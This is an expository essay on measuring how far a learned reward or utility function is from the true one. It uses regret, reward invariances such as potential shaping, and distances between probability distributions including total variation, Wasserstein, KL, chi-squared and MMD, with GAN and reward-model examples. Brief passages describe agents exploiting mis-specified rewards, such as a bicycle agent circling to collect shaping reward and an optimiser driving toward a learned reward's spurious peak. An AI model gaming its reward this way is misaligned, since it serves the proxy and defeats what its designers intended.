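# Measuring how far a learned objective is from the true one: lessons from distances between probability distributions

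## What is being compared, and when are two objectives the same?

In decision theory and machine learning, an objective is a function that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Someone who acts on an objective tries to make that number as large as possible on average. For a single choice, economists call the objective a utility function. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act over many steps, the objective is a reward function, which gives a number to every step.

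For many tasks, nobody can write down the objective. Engineers instead fit a function to data, such as demonstrations of the task or people's choices between pairs of attempts, and train a system to maximise that function. The fitted function is the learned objective, and what people want is the true objective. We would like to know how far apart the two are before training the system.

The usual checks only partly show how far a learned reward is from the true one. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a family of reward distances, points out that a held-out test set can only show that the learned reward is accurate on data of the same kind, and optimisation moves the system's behaviour away from that data. One can instead train a system on the learned reward and score the result with the true one, but this takes a lot of computation, and a bad score could mean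 either that the reward was wrong or that the training failed.

A good score can mislead too. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The trained agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. The computation needed for training can also be reason enough to compare the reward functions themselves. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores learned rewards by how they rank a set of recorded behaviours, because training any policy in its environments would take too long.

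Both functions are lists of numbers, but comparing them directly is difficult because very different lists can describe the same preferences.

### A single choice

Suppose an objective values three outcomes of a journey, arriving early, on time or late, at 10, 8 and 0. An action rarely determines the outcome, but it gives a probability distribution over outcomes, say 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The action's expected value is the sum of each outcome's probability times its value, here 2 + 4 + 0 = 6, which is the dot product of the two lists. An objective affects choice only through these expected values, so a natural way to compare two objectives is to check whether they rank all distributions the same way.

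Adding 50 to every outcome's utility or doubling every utility leaves the rankings unchanged. Skalse and colleagues cite the well-known result that two utility functions U and V give the same preferences between all distributions exactly when V = aU + b, with a positive. In the example, arriving on time is exactly as good under U as an 80% chance of early and a 20% chance of late. If V ranks every distribution as U does, the same tie must hold under V, so V's value for "on time" is 80% of the way from its value for "late" to its value for "early". V's values for the best and worst outcomes therefore determine all the values in between. This means a utility function has no natural zero or unit, and the missing unit is also a philosophical problem.

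### Many steps

The standard model for decisions over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state when an agent takes a given action in a given state. It also has a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to moving from state s to state s′ by action a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value J(π) is the average discounted total reward an agent gets by following it.

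Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an environment small enough to work through by hand. From a start state, the agent can go to a goal either directly or through a stopover. Suppose that it then stays at the goal forever with no further reward, that the discount factor γ is 0.9, and that the rewards are 5 for the direct move, 1 for the move to the stopover, and 5 for the move from the stopover to the goal. Going directly is then worth 5, and going through the stopover is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

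The same sum can be arranged differently. Count how often each policy makes each move, with later visits discounted. The direct policy makes the direct move once and then waits at the goal for a discounted count of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The stopover policy has a count of 1 for the move to the stopover, 0.9 for the move on to the goal, and 8.1 for waiting. This list of discounted frequencies is the policy's occupancy measure, η. Multiplying each count by the reward for that move and adding up gives back 5 and 5.5, so

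J(π) = η · R.

The occupancy measure η captures all the dynamics, discounting and behaviour, and R captures all the preferences. The counts add up to 10 for both policies, and in general to 1/(1 − γ), so dividing by that total turns an occupancy measure into an ordinary probability distribution over steps. Expected reward over a long sequence is then the same kind of dot product as expected utility in the journey example. Unlike a single choice, however, a policy can only produce the distributions that the environment permits.

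### Regret and distance

Regret is the true value lost by following the learned objective. If the learned reward in the example favours the direct route, the agent gets 5 instead of the possible 5.5, so the regret is 0.5. This is only about 9% of the best value, but it is everything the agent's choices could affect, because no policy here does worse than 5. Skalse and colleagues therefore divide regret by the range of attainable true value, the best J minus the worst, which makes it 1 in this case. They also count losses that occur before the learned reward is fully optimised. Worst-case regret is the largest drop in true value from switching one policy for another that the learned reward ranks at least as high.

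A distance between objectives should provide information about regret without requiring anyone to train a policy. In mathematics, a metric is a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions, obeys the triangle inequality (going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly), and is zero only between identical things. The last requirement is too strict for objectives, because U and 2U + 50 are different functions but we want the distance between them to be zero. A pseudometric keeps the other requirements but allows a distance of zero between different things.

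The triangle inequality is useful when querying the true reward takes a lot of resources, a case Gleave and colleagues consider. After obtaining a stand-in within ε of the true reward, one can compare every later candidate with the stand-in instead. A candidate's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε.

### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

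We still have to decide which rewards should be at distance zero from each other. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every J by that number, so rescaling works the same way as it did for a single choice. The next kind of change is possible only when there are several steps.

People who train agents often add small rewards along the way to speed up learning, but these can lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle agent that loses 1 per step and gains 100 at the goal, with no discounting. If it also gains 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward nets +2 and a step back loses 1. The agent can then collect unlimited reward by moving back and forth without reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded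 an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The fix is to take back the reward for entering a state when the agent leaves it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) makes this exact by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on for later steps. If Φ is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on the starting state and not on what the agent does, so every policy's value changes by the same amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) traces the effect state by state. The value of being in s and the value of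 each action in s both fall by Φ(s), so the comparison between actions doesn't change.

In the three-state example, suppose the stopover has potential −100 and the other states have potential 0. The move to the stopover now has reward 1 − 90 = −89, and the move onward has reward 5 + 100 = 105. The policy that goes through the stopover still has a value of −89 + 0.9 × 105 = 5.5.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that every step round a loop can carry a positive shaping reward; only the discounted total is the same for all policies. For example, a potential of −10 everywhere, with γ = 0.9, adds 1 to every step. Adding a constant to the reward is therefore a special case of potential shaping, at least when the process runs forever. In episodes that end, terminal states must have potential zero for the guarantee to hold, as *Automating Potential-based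 Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. A constant bonus per step is then generally not potential shaping, because it favours policies that prolong the episode.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding a reward not of the potential form changes the best policy in some environments. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives an intuition for this. Suppose adding a reward F never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the original reward was. This must hold when the original reward is zero everywhere, in which case all policies are optimal. So all policies must also be optimal under F alone.

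The last harmless change, next-state redistribution, is any change that moves reward among an action's possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each action in each state the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, with rewards of 10 and 0. Changing these rewards to 5 and 5, or to 1000 and −990, keeps the action's expected reward at 5, and J depends on the rewards only through such expected values. Next-state redistribution also covers arbitrary changes to the rewards of steps with probability zero, so it requires either random outcomes or steps that cannot happen.

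### The policy-ordering theorem

In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and next-state redistribution turns one into the other. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains the first proof, and Skalse and Abate give a full proof for finite sets of states and actions where every state is reachable.

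One direction is straightforward, since each change turns J into aJ + b with a > 0. For the other direction, J is a dot product with the occupancy measure, so it is linear in that measure, and the occupancy measures of all policies fill a solid region with no holes. Two linear functions that put the points of such a region in the same order can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Scaling removes the factor, and a potential on the starting states removes the constant. Counting dimensions then shows that two rewards which give every policy the same value differ only by shaping and redistribution.

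With three states and two actions, a reward function R has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 entries. The occupancy measures span 4 dimensions, which leaves 14 in which R can change without changing any policy's value. Redistribution accounts for 12 of these. Shaping accounts for the other 2, since it has 3 dimensions and loses 1 because the average potential at the start must be zero. Every change to R that preserves all policies' values is therefore a combination of redistribution and shaping.

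If constant shifts in J are also allowed, 15 of the 18 dimensions do not affect choice. The remaining 3 correspond to one number per state, which measures how much better one action is than the other when later behaviour is held constant. Scaling then leaves only the proportions between these three numbers.

Requiring two objectives to rank all policies the same way is stricter than requiring them to have the same best policy. In the example with A, B and C, the user's objective and the faulty learned reward have the same best policy as long as A is reachable. Skalse and Abate describe the larger class of changes that preserve the best policy but not necessarily the full ranking. The stricter standard seems right for a learned objective, because training often stops short of the optimum, and the result then depends on how the objective ranks imperfect policies.

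The words "in a given environment" matter because redistribution depends on the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate construct two rewards on a grid that both favour moving right under one set of dynamics, while under another set one favours right and the other left. Gleave and colleagues want a comparison that still holds when the dynamics change, so they count only scaling and shaping as harmless. Shaping, however, depends on the discount factor. If γ is 0.89 instead of 0.9, the stopover route is worth 4.45 under the shaped reward with −89 and 105, and 5.45 under the original, against 5 for going direct. Changing γ by 0.01 therefore makes the direct route best under the shaped reward, while the stopover is still best under the original.

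### Why raw squared distance fails

The obvious way to compare two lists of numbers is to take the square root of the sum of their squared differences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies distances of this type to rewards and treats them as the strongest of its measures of error, because they require the whole reward function to match, not just the best action. This is correct when the distance is zero, since identical rewards are equivalent, but a nonzero distance can correspond to almost any degree of difference between the objectives.

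Skalse and colleagues show this with rescaled copies of one reward. Here are the distances in the three-state example, with one entry per possible move:

| Rewards compared | Raw distance | Ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| R and 100R | 707 | identical |
| R and its shaped version | 135 | identical |
| 0.01R and −0.01R | 0.14 | reversed |

The closest pair is the one in which the learned objective makes the agent do the worst thing available. Better data or more careful estimation would not change this, because these distances are exact. A larger factor or potential would push the equivalent pairs arbitrarily far apart, and a smaller factor would bring the opposed pair as close together as one likes.

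A small raw distance does limit how much a policy's value can differ between two rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that this difference is at most the largest single difference in reward, divided by 1 − γ. For 0.01R and −0.01R the largest difference in reward is 0.1, so the values can differ by at most 1. But the best and worst policies under 0.01R differ in value by only 0.005, so the bound does not rule out ending up with the worst one.

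## How do statisticians choose among distances between distributions?

Raw squared distance fails for objectives because its size has no fixed relation to how the objectives rank policies. Statisticians have long faced a similar problem in choosing among the many distances between probability distributions, since two distributions can be very close under one distance and as far apart as possible under another. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, review ten of these distances. They suggest asking whether a distance's interpretation suits the problem, what theoretical properties it has, and whether there are good techniques for bounding it.

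### Five distances

In the journey from the previous section, suppose that a traveller who takes the bus arrives early (by 10 minutes), on time or late (by 30 minutes) with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that the train changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. We call the bus distribution P and the train distribution Q.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

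TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The total variation distance here is 0.2, the difference in the chance of being late. Its values run from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that X and Y differ when we draw X from P and Y from Q, linking the two draws so that they agree as often as possible.

Wasserstein-1 needs a distance d(x, y) between outcomes. It is the least average distance over which we have to move probability to turn P into Q:

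W(P, Q) = min E[d(X, Y)], over all ways of drawing X from P and Y from Q together.

To turn the bus's distribution into the train's, we move 0.2 of the probability from "late" to "early", which are 40 minutes apart, so W is 0.2 × 40 = 8 minutes. W also equals the largest difference between the average of h under P and its average under Q, over all functions h with |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ d(x, y). Mathematicians call these functions 1-Lipschitz.

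The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much log-probability a forecaster loses on average by announcing Q when the outcomes follow P. KL(P, Q) is 0.191 in the example, but KL(Q, P) is 0.167, so the order matters. KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality either, and it is infinite if Q assigns zero probability to something that can happen under P.

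The chi-squared distance is the statistic from the classical goodness-of-fit test, and it divides each squared difference by the probability under Q:

χ²(P, Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x).

The bus and the train differ by 0.2 on both "early" and "late". But "early" contributes 0.1 and "late" contributes 0.4, because the train is early four times as often as it is late.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel k(x, y), a score for how similar two outcomes are. With X and X′ drawn independently from P, and Y and Y′ from Q,

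MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)].

This is the similarity within each distribution minus the similarity across them. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how close two outcomes must be to count as similar. Fuge (2025) explains in the university textbook chapter *Measuring Distribution Distances* that a small bandwidth makes MMD sensitive to local detail and a large one makes it sensitive to broad trends. In the example, MMD is 0.28 with a bandwidth of 5 minutes and 0.18 with one of 40 minutes, because the wider kernel assigns a fairly high similarity to early and late arrivals.

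### Two families

Total variation, Wasserstein-1 and MMD are all integral probability metrics. Each one is the largest gap between averages under P and Q, over some class of test functions h:

max over h in the class of |E_P[h] − E_Q[h]|.

Agrawal and Horel (2021), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, describe an integral probability metric as the largest difference between a function's expected values under two distributions, over all functions in a chosen class. For Wasserstein-1, the class is the 1-Lipschitz functions. For total variation, it is every function with values between −½ and ½, and for MMD, it is a set of functions built from the kernel, with a limit on their size.

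If h is a utility function, this gap is the error in expected utility from using one distribution in place of the other. With the earlier utilities of 10, 8 and 0, the expected utility is 6 for the bus and 8 for the train, a gap of 2. Total variation limits the gap to the range of the utilities times TV, which is 10 × 0.2 = 2. The gap equals this limit because all the probability that moves goes from the worst outcome to the best. Wasserstein-1 limits the gap to the steepest slope of the utility, here 8 points in 30 minutes, times W, which gives 2.13. Test functions thus have the same form as objectives, so the next section looks for matching distances between objectives.

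KL and chi-squared belong to the f-divergences, which have the form

Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)), with f convex and f(1) = 0.

An f-divergence is KL when f(t) = t log t, chi-squared when f(t) = (t − 1)², and total variation when f(t) = ½|t − 1|. Every f-divergence depends only on the ratios of probabilities, so it does not account for which outcomes are near each other.

Total variation is therefore in both families. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, proved that, up to a constant factor, nothing else is, apart from two trivial cases. One is the distance that is always zero, which comes from using only constant test functions. The other is infinite unless the distributions are identical, and comes from allowing every function. The proof uses the fact that all integral probability metrics are symmetric and obey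 the triangle inequality. An f-divergence has both properties only if the graph of f consists of two straight lines that meet at t = 1, and that always gives a multiple of total variation. (They define total variation without the ½, so their values are twice those used here.)

The families are still related. Agrawal and Horel rewrite a classical formula for KL as

KL(P, Q) = max over g of { E_P[g] − E_Q[g] − log E_Q[exp(g − E_Q[g])] }.

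This is again a gap between averages, but g can now be any bounded function, and the last term is a penalty that grows with how much g varies under Q. An integral probability metric restricts g to a fixed class of functions instead of using this penalty.

### Inequalities

Gibbs and Su collect bounds between the distances. These are the main ones, and the second line is for finite sets of outcomes:

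2·TV² ≤ KL ≤ log(1 + χ²)

d_min·TV ≤ W ≤ diam·TV

The first bound is Pinsker's inequality, which Agrawal and Horel describe as the best quadratic lower bound on KL in terms of total variation. The second follows because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average of P(x)/Q(x) under P is 1 + χ². In the second line, d_min is the smallest distance between two different outcomes and diam is the largest. A fraction TV of the probability has to move, and each part of it moves at least d_min and at most diam. For the bus and the train, the two lines become 0.08 ≤ 0.191 ≤ 0.405 and 2 ≤ 8 ≤ 8.

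Statisticians use these bounds to work with whichever distance is easiest and then convert the result into a bound on another. Gibbs and Su mention that Diaconis and Saloff-Coste bounded the chi-squared distance of a random process from its long-run distribution, which also gave them bounds on KL and total variation.

Pinsker's inequality has no general converse. If P gives a one-in-a-million chance to something that Q rules out, TV can be as small as 0.000001, but KL is infinite. Wasserstein-1 and TV do bound each other on a finite set, and a later section examines this kind of equivalence for reward distances. With infinitely many outcomes, d_min can be zero and diam can be infinite, which makes the bounds useless.

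### Convergence, and three examples

A sequence of distributions Pₙ converges in distribution, or converges weakly, to P if the average of h under Pₙ approaches its average under P for every bounded, continuous function h. The central limit theorem is the best-known example. It implies that the number of heads in n fair coin tosses, minus its mean and divided by its standard deviation, converges in distribution to the standard normal as n grows. Yet Gibbs and Su point out that the total variation distance between this standardized count and the normal is 1 for every n. This is because the count takes only finitely many values, and the normal distribution gives any finite set probability zero.

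The next two examples compare a changing distribution on the number line with a point mass at 0, a distribution that always gives 0. In the first, the changing distribution is a point mass at a small number ε. In the second, which Gibbs and Su take from a textbook by Dudley, it gives n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. The MMD values are for a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1, small ε and large n.

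| Compared with a point mass at 0 | TV | W | KL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass at ε | 1 | ε | infinite | about ε |
| Probability 1/n at n, the rest at 0 | 1/n | 1 | infinite one way, about 1/n the other | about 1.4/n |

Both converge in distribution to the point mass at 0, the first as ε shrinks and the second as n grows. Total variation distance does not shrink in the first case, because the two points are different outcomes however close they are. In the second case, Wasserstein-1 distance does not shrink, because the probability that has to be moved gets smaller but the distance it has to move grows in proportion.

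Whether the second result is a defect depends on what the numbers represent. If they are financial losses, a 1/n chance of losing n gives an average loss of 1 for every n, while the limiting distribution gives an average loss of 0. Wasserstein-1 reflects this difference, but convergence in distribution does not, because its test functions must be bounded and the loss is unbounded.

Gibbs and Su set out which distances correspond to convergence in distribution. When the distance between outcomes is bounded, Wasserstein-1 goes to zero exactly when the distributions converge. When it is unbounded, Wasserstein-1 going to zero still implies convergence, but the reverse can fail. Convergence in total variation, KL or chi-squared is stronger than convergence in distribution, though total variation is equivalent to it on a finite set. MMD with a Gaussian kernel goes to zero whenever the distributions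 converge, because the kernel is bounded and continuous. The Prokhorov metric goes to zero exactly when the distributions converge, even on unbounded spaces, but it is hard to compute.

The disagreement in the third example is about size. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions on ten points with the uniform distribution, which gives each point 0.1. One is lopsided, giving 0.6 to the first point, 0.1 to each of the next four and nothing to the rest. The other is balanced, giving 0.2 to each of the first five points. I added the chi-squared values, and the Wasserstein-1 values for points one unit apart on a line.

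| Distance from uniform | TV | KL | χ² | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.5 | 1.075 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 | 2.5 |

Total variation adds up the excess probability, so it is the same whether one point has an excess of 0.5 or five points have 0.1 each. KL and chi-squared are larger when one point has all the excess, because the largest ratio to the uniform probability is then 6 instead of 2.

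The answer to a practical question, such as how long to run a random process, can depend on which distance has to be small. Gibbs and Su describe a process with n coordinates, each taking one of 2ⁿ values, that repeatedly picks a coordinate and replaces its value at random. Su had shown that the process gets close to uniform within about n log n steps in total variation, but needs 2n log n steps in KL and n² log 2 in chi-squared.

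### What decides the choice

A statistician can often choose a distance by considering how the result will be used. Total variation suits someone who needs every event to have nearly the right probability, or every bounded loss to have nearly the right average. Wasserstein-1 suits someone who needs nearly the right average for losses that change gradually with the outcome. Gibbs and Su report that KL is a natural choice when a logarithmic score describes the preferences, as it does for the forecaster above. Sriperumbudur and colleagues relate Wasserstein-1 to classifiers. If a function is at least 1 on every point of one sample and at most −1 on every point of the other, its steepest slope must be at least 2/W, where W is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the samples. Samples that are close together therefore need a steep function to separate them.

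The statistician also has to decide which changes should not affect the distance. Relabelling the outcomes in the same way for both distributions never changes total variation, KL or chi-squared, but it can change Wasserstein-1. If we spread the balanced distribution over every other point instead of the first five, its Wasserstein-1 distance from uniform falls from 2.5 to 0.5, while the other three distances stay the same. Relabelling should make no difference if the outcomes are blood groups, but it should if they are arrival times. KL also adds up over independent parts, so the KL between bus and train over ten independent journeys is 1.91. Total variation does not add up this way and can never exceed 1.

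When two distributions don't overlap, KL and chi-squared are infinite and total variation is 1, however far apart the distributions are. Wasserstein-1 still measures the size of the gap. MMD also reflects it, but only until the gap is much wider than the kernel's bandwidth. Beyond that, the similarity between points from different distributions is practically zero, so moving the distributions further apart barely changes MMD.

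The direction of KL matters when two distributions only partly overlap. Fuge fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Minimising KL(data, model) gives a wide curve that covers both humps, because the model must not give low probability to anything common in the data. Minimising KL(model, data) often gives a curve that covers only one hump, because leaving out the other carries no direct penalty.

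Finally, statisticians usually have only samples, and some distances are much easier to estimate from samples than others. The obvious estimate of total variation compares the two samples as if they were the whole distributions. For continuous data, this estimate is not consistent. Two samples from the same distribution will almost surely share no values, so the estimate is 1 however many observations we collect, while the true distance is 0. Sriperumbudur and colleagues cite a more general result by Devroye and Györfi. Whatever method we use to estimate a distribution from data, there is some distribution for which the estimate always gets the probability of some event wrong by more than ¼. We can therefore estimate total variation reliably only if we assume something about the distributions, such as smoothness.

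KL has consistent estimators, but they can converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the distributions. Sriperumbudur and colleagues estimate Wasserstein-1 with a linear program. They show that, for m observations on a bounded convex region in d > 2 dimensions, the error shrinks at least as fast as about m^(−1/d). At that rate, halving the error in 20 dimensions takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much data. The error of the MMD estimate shrinks like m^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, so halving it takes four times as much data.

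This makes MMD look better than it is, because the distance itself can shrink as dimensions are added. Sriperumbudur and colleagues give an exact formula for two normal distributions with variance 2 whose means differ by 1 in every coordinate, using a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1:

MMD = 5^(−d/4) · √(2 − 2e^(−d/10)).

This value is 0.29 in one dimension, 0.12 in five and 0.0004 in twenty, although the means get further apart with every added coordinate. A guaranteed error of order m^(−1/2) falls below 0.0004 only when m is in the millions. A wider bandwidth would help, but the statistician would then have to choose how wide to make it.

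An estimate of one distance can give a lower bound on another. With a Gaussian kernel, total variation is at least half of MMD, and Pinsker's inequality turns this into a lower bound on KL. Such bounds can show that two distributions are different, but not that they are close.

### Wasserstein GANs: a choice based on topology

In 2017, machine learning researchers chose a distance mainly for its topology, meaning which sequences of distributions converge under it. They worked on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network turns random noise into images and a discriminator network learns to tell these from real ones. If the discriminator were the best possible after every update, training the original GAN would minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from their 50:50 mixture, and it never exceeds log 2.

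In *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou argued that this is the wrong distance for images. Realistic images occupy a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values, so the generated and real distributions hardly overlap. In their example, the real data are uniform on a vertical segment, and the generator produces the same segment shifted sideways by θ. For every θ except 0, total variation is 1, Jensen–Shannon is log 2 and KL is infinite, so none of them shows which way to shift the segment. Wasserstein-1 is |θ|, and its slope does show this. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that if the generator's output changes continuously with its parameters, so does Wasserstein-1, and that this is false for Jensen–Shannon and KL.

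"Wasserstein GAN" uses the second formula for the distance and trains a network, the critic, to approximate the best 1-Lipschitz function. It keeps the function from getting too steep by clipping the network's weights to a small range, which the paper calls "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". The paper reports more stable training and a loss that fell as the images improved.

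Later work cast doubt on whether these networks minimise Wasserstein-1. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested a popular version that replaces clipping with a penalty on the critic's slope. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 images, for which a linear program gives the exact distance, 41.21. After 300,000 updates, the critic's estimate was still about ten times too small. In real training, the critic typically gets ten updates or fewer before the generator changes. They also extrapolated that, for a simple normal distribution in 20 dimensions, reducing the error from sampling to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

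A better approximation also made the pictures worse. Stanczuk and colleagues trained a version that computes the distance between small batches of images accurately, and it produced blurry faces. They attribute this partly to the use of batches, because a generator that outputs real photographs scores worse on the batch distance than one that outputs a few blurry, average-looking images. They also attribute it to the distance between outcomes, which here compares images pixel by pixel and is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike. They think the original method succeeded because it limited the critic's slope, which may stabilise training whatever the loss, and because its settings were good. They cite a large experiment by Lucic and colleagues in which ordinary GANs did about as well once properly tuned.

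In *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) constructed pairs of distributions for which they knew both the exact Wasserstein-1 distance and its gradient, the direction in which each generated image should move. None of the methods they tested computed the distance accurately in high dimensions, but many gave a useful approximation of the gradient. The generator's updates use only the gradient, so training can reduce the distance somewhat even when the reported value is wrong.

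The continuity theorems are still correct, but they apply to the exact distance, which nobody was computing. The argument against Jensen–Shannon has the same weakness because it assumes a perfect discriminator. Real discriminators are imperfect, which may be why ordinary GANs can learn from a distance that in theory gives them no useful gradient.

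## Does each distance between distributions have a matching distance between objectives?

An integral probability metric compares two distributions by finding the test function whose average differs most between them. We can also start with a given function, the error in a learned objective, and ask how much harm it does when behaviour shifts from one distribution to another.

### From error to loss

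Let U be the true objective and V the learned one. Suppose that Q has at least as high an average under V as P has, so that someone who follows V may choose Q over P. The true loss from this choice is E_P[U] − E_Q[U]. Writing U as V + (U − V) splits the loss into two parts:

E_P[U] − E_Q[U] = (E_P[U − V] − E_Q[U − V]) − (E_Q[V] − E_P[V]).

The last bracket is the gain that V predicts, which is never negative here. Dropping it gives

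E_P[U] − E_Q[U] ≤ E_P[U − V] − E_Q[U − V].

The true loss is therefore at most the difference between the average errors under P and Q. An error that is the same for every outcome causes no true loss, however large it is.

The following example has four outcomes. The reference distribution is the behaviour on which someone fitted V.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
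| True objective U | 0 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Learned objective V | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Error U − V | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

V equals U on outcomes that make up 99.9% of the reference distribution, and the correlation between them under that distribution is 0.93. But outcome 4, the worst outcome under U, is the best under V. The error has a range of 10 but a standard deviation of only 0.316 under the reference distribution.

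Maximising V without restriction moves all the probability to outcome 4. The average of V rises from 0.905 to 7, a predicted gain of 6.095. The average of U falls from 0.895 to −3, a true loss of 3.895. The average error goes from −0.01 to −10, a change of 9.99, which is the sum of the predicted gain and the true loss. The bound overstates the loss by exactly the predicted gain, so it is tight only when the average of V is about the same under P and Q.

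### Five pairs

We usually don't know which Q the optimiser will choose, so it helps to bound the gap in average error by the product of the error's size and the distance between P and Q. Each distance from the previous section has its own matching measure of size. The last column gives each pair's bound for the move from the reference to outcome 4, where the actual gap is 9.99. For Wasserstein-1 and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), we treat the outcomes as points one unit apart on a line.

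| Distance between P and Q | Size of the error | Bound in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Range | 10 × 0.999 = 9.99 |
| Wasserstein-1 | Steepest slope (Lipschitz constant) | 10 × 2.099 = 20.99 |
| Square root of chi-squared | Standard deviation under the reference | 0.316 × 31.6 = 9.99 |
| KL, as √(2KL) | σ, a bound on exponential moments | 2.688 × 3.717 = 9.99 |
| MMD | Kernel norm | 13.88 × 1.082 = 15.0 |

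**Total variation.** As with utility in the previous section, the gap in expected error between two distributions is at most the error's range times their TV. This holds because subtracting the midpoint of the error's range and dividing by the range's width turns the error into one of total variation's test functions.

**Wasserstein-1.** Moving a unit of probability from x to y changes the average error by at most the error's steepest slope times the distance from x to y. Turning P into Q with the least total movement therefore changes the average error by at most the steepest slope times W. The bound is loose in the example because it applies the slope between outcomes 3 and 4 to the whole distance moved, although the error is flat between outcomes 1 and 3. If every two different outcomes were one unit apart, the slope would equal the range, W would equal TV, and the bound would again be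 9.99.

**Chi-squared.** For this pair P must be the reference distribution. Write D for the error U − V, and m for its average under P. Then

E_Q[D] − E_P[D] = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x) − 1) · (D(x) − m).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of this sum is at most the product of the two brackets' root mean squares under P, which are √χ²(Q, P) and the standard deviation of D. Agrawal and Horel derive the same inequality from a general duality theorem and identify it as the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound from statistics.

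In the example, the standard deviation is only 0.316, but chi-squared is 1/0.001 − 1 = 999, and 0.316 × √999 = 9.99, which is the full shift. The two brackets are proportional because each has one value on outcomes 1 to 3 and another on outcome 4, so Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality.

This pair already appears in the theory of reward models. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that draw several answers from a language model and use a learned reward to choose among them. The paper measures the learned reward's error by its mean squared error on answers from the original model, which developers can reduce by fitting the reward to such answers. It measures the shift to a better policy by coverage, which is the ratio of the better policy's probabilities to the original model's, averaged under the better policy. Coverage equals 1 + χ². For the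 move to outcome 4, the mean squared error is 0.1 and the coverage is 1000, so the square root of their product is 10.

Huang and colleagues also show that a better selection method cannot remove this kind of loss. For any method that chooses answers this way, they construct a true and a learned reward for which the method falls short of some better policy by at least ¼√(coverage × mean squared error). The coverage is that of the better policy, so the loss remains even if the method stays close to the original model.

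**KL.** This pair comes from a formula by Donsker and Varadhan, the "classical formula" of the previous section. It implies that, for any bounded function g,

KL(Q, P) ≥ E_Q[g] − log E_P[exp(g)].

To prove this directly, let G be the distribution proportional to P(x)·exp(g(x)). Expanding the logarithm gives KL(Q, G) = KL(Q, P) − E_Q[g] + log E_P[exp(g)], and a KL divergence is never negative.

Now let w = V − U, the amount by which V overrates each outcome, and set g = t(w − E_P[w]) for a positive number t. Rearranging gives

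E_Q[w] − E_P[w] ≤ (KL(Q, P) + log E_P[exp(t(w − E_P[w]))]) / t.

The left-hand side is the same gap in average error as before. The bound now depends on the size of the error through its exponential moments, the averages of exp(t(w − E_P[w])), which weight large overratings heavily even if they are rare. In the example, KL is log 1000 = 6.91. The bound is 14.1 with t = 0.5 and 10.03 with t = 1, and it approaches 9.99 as t grows.

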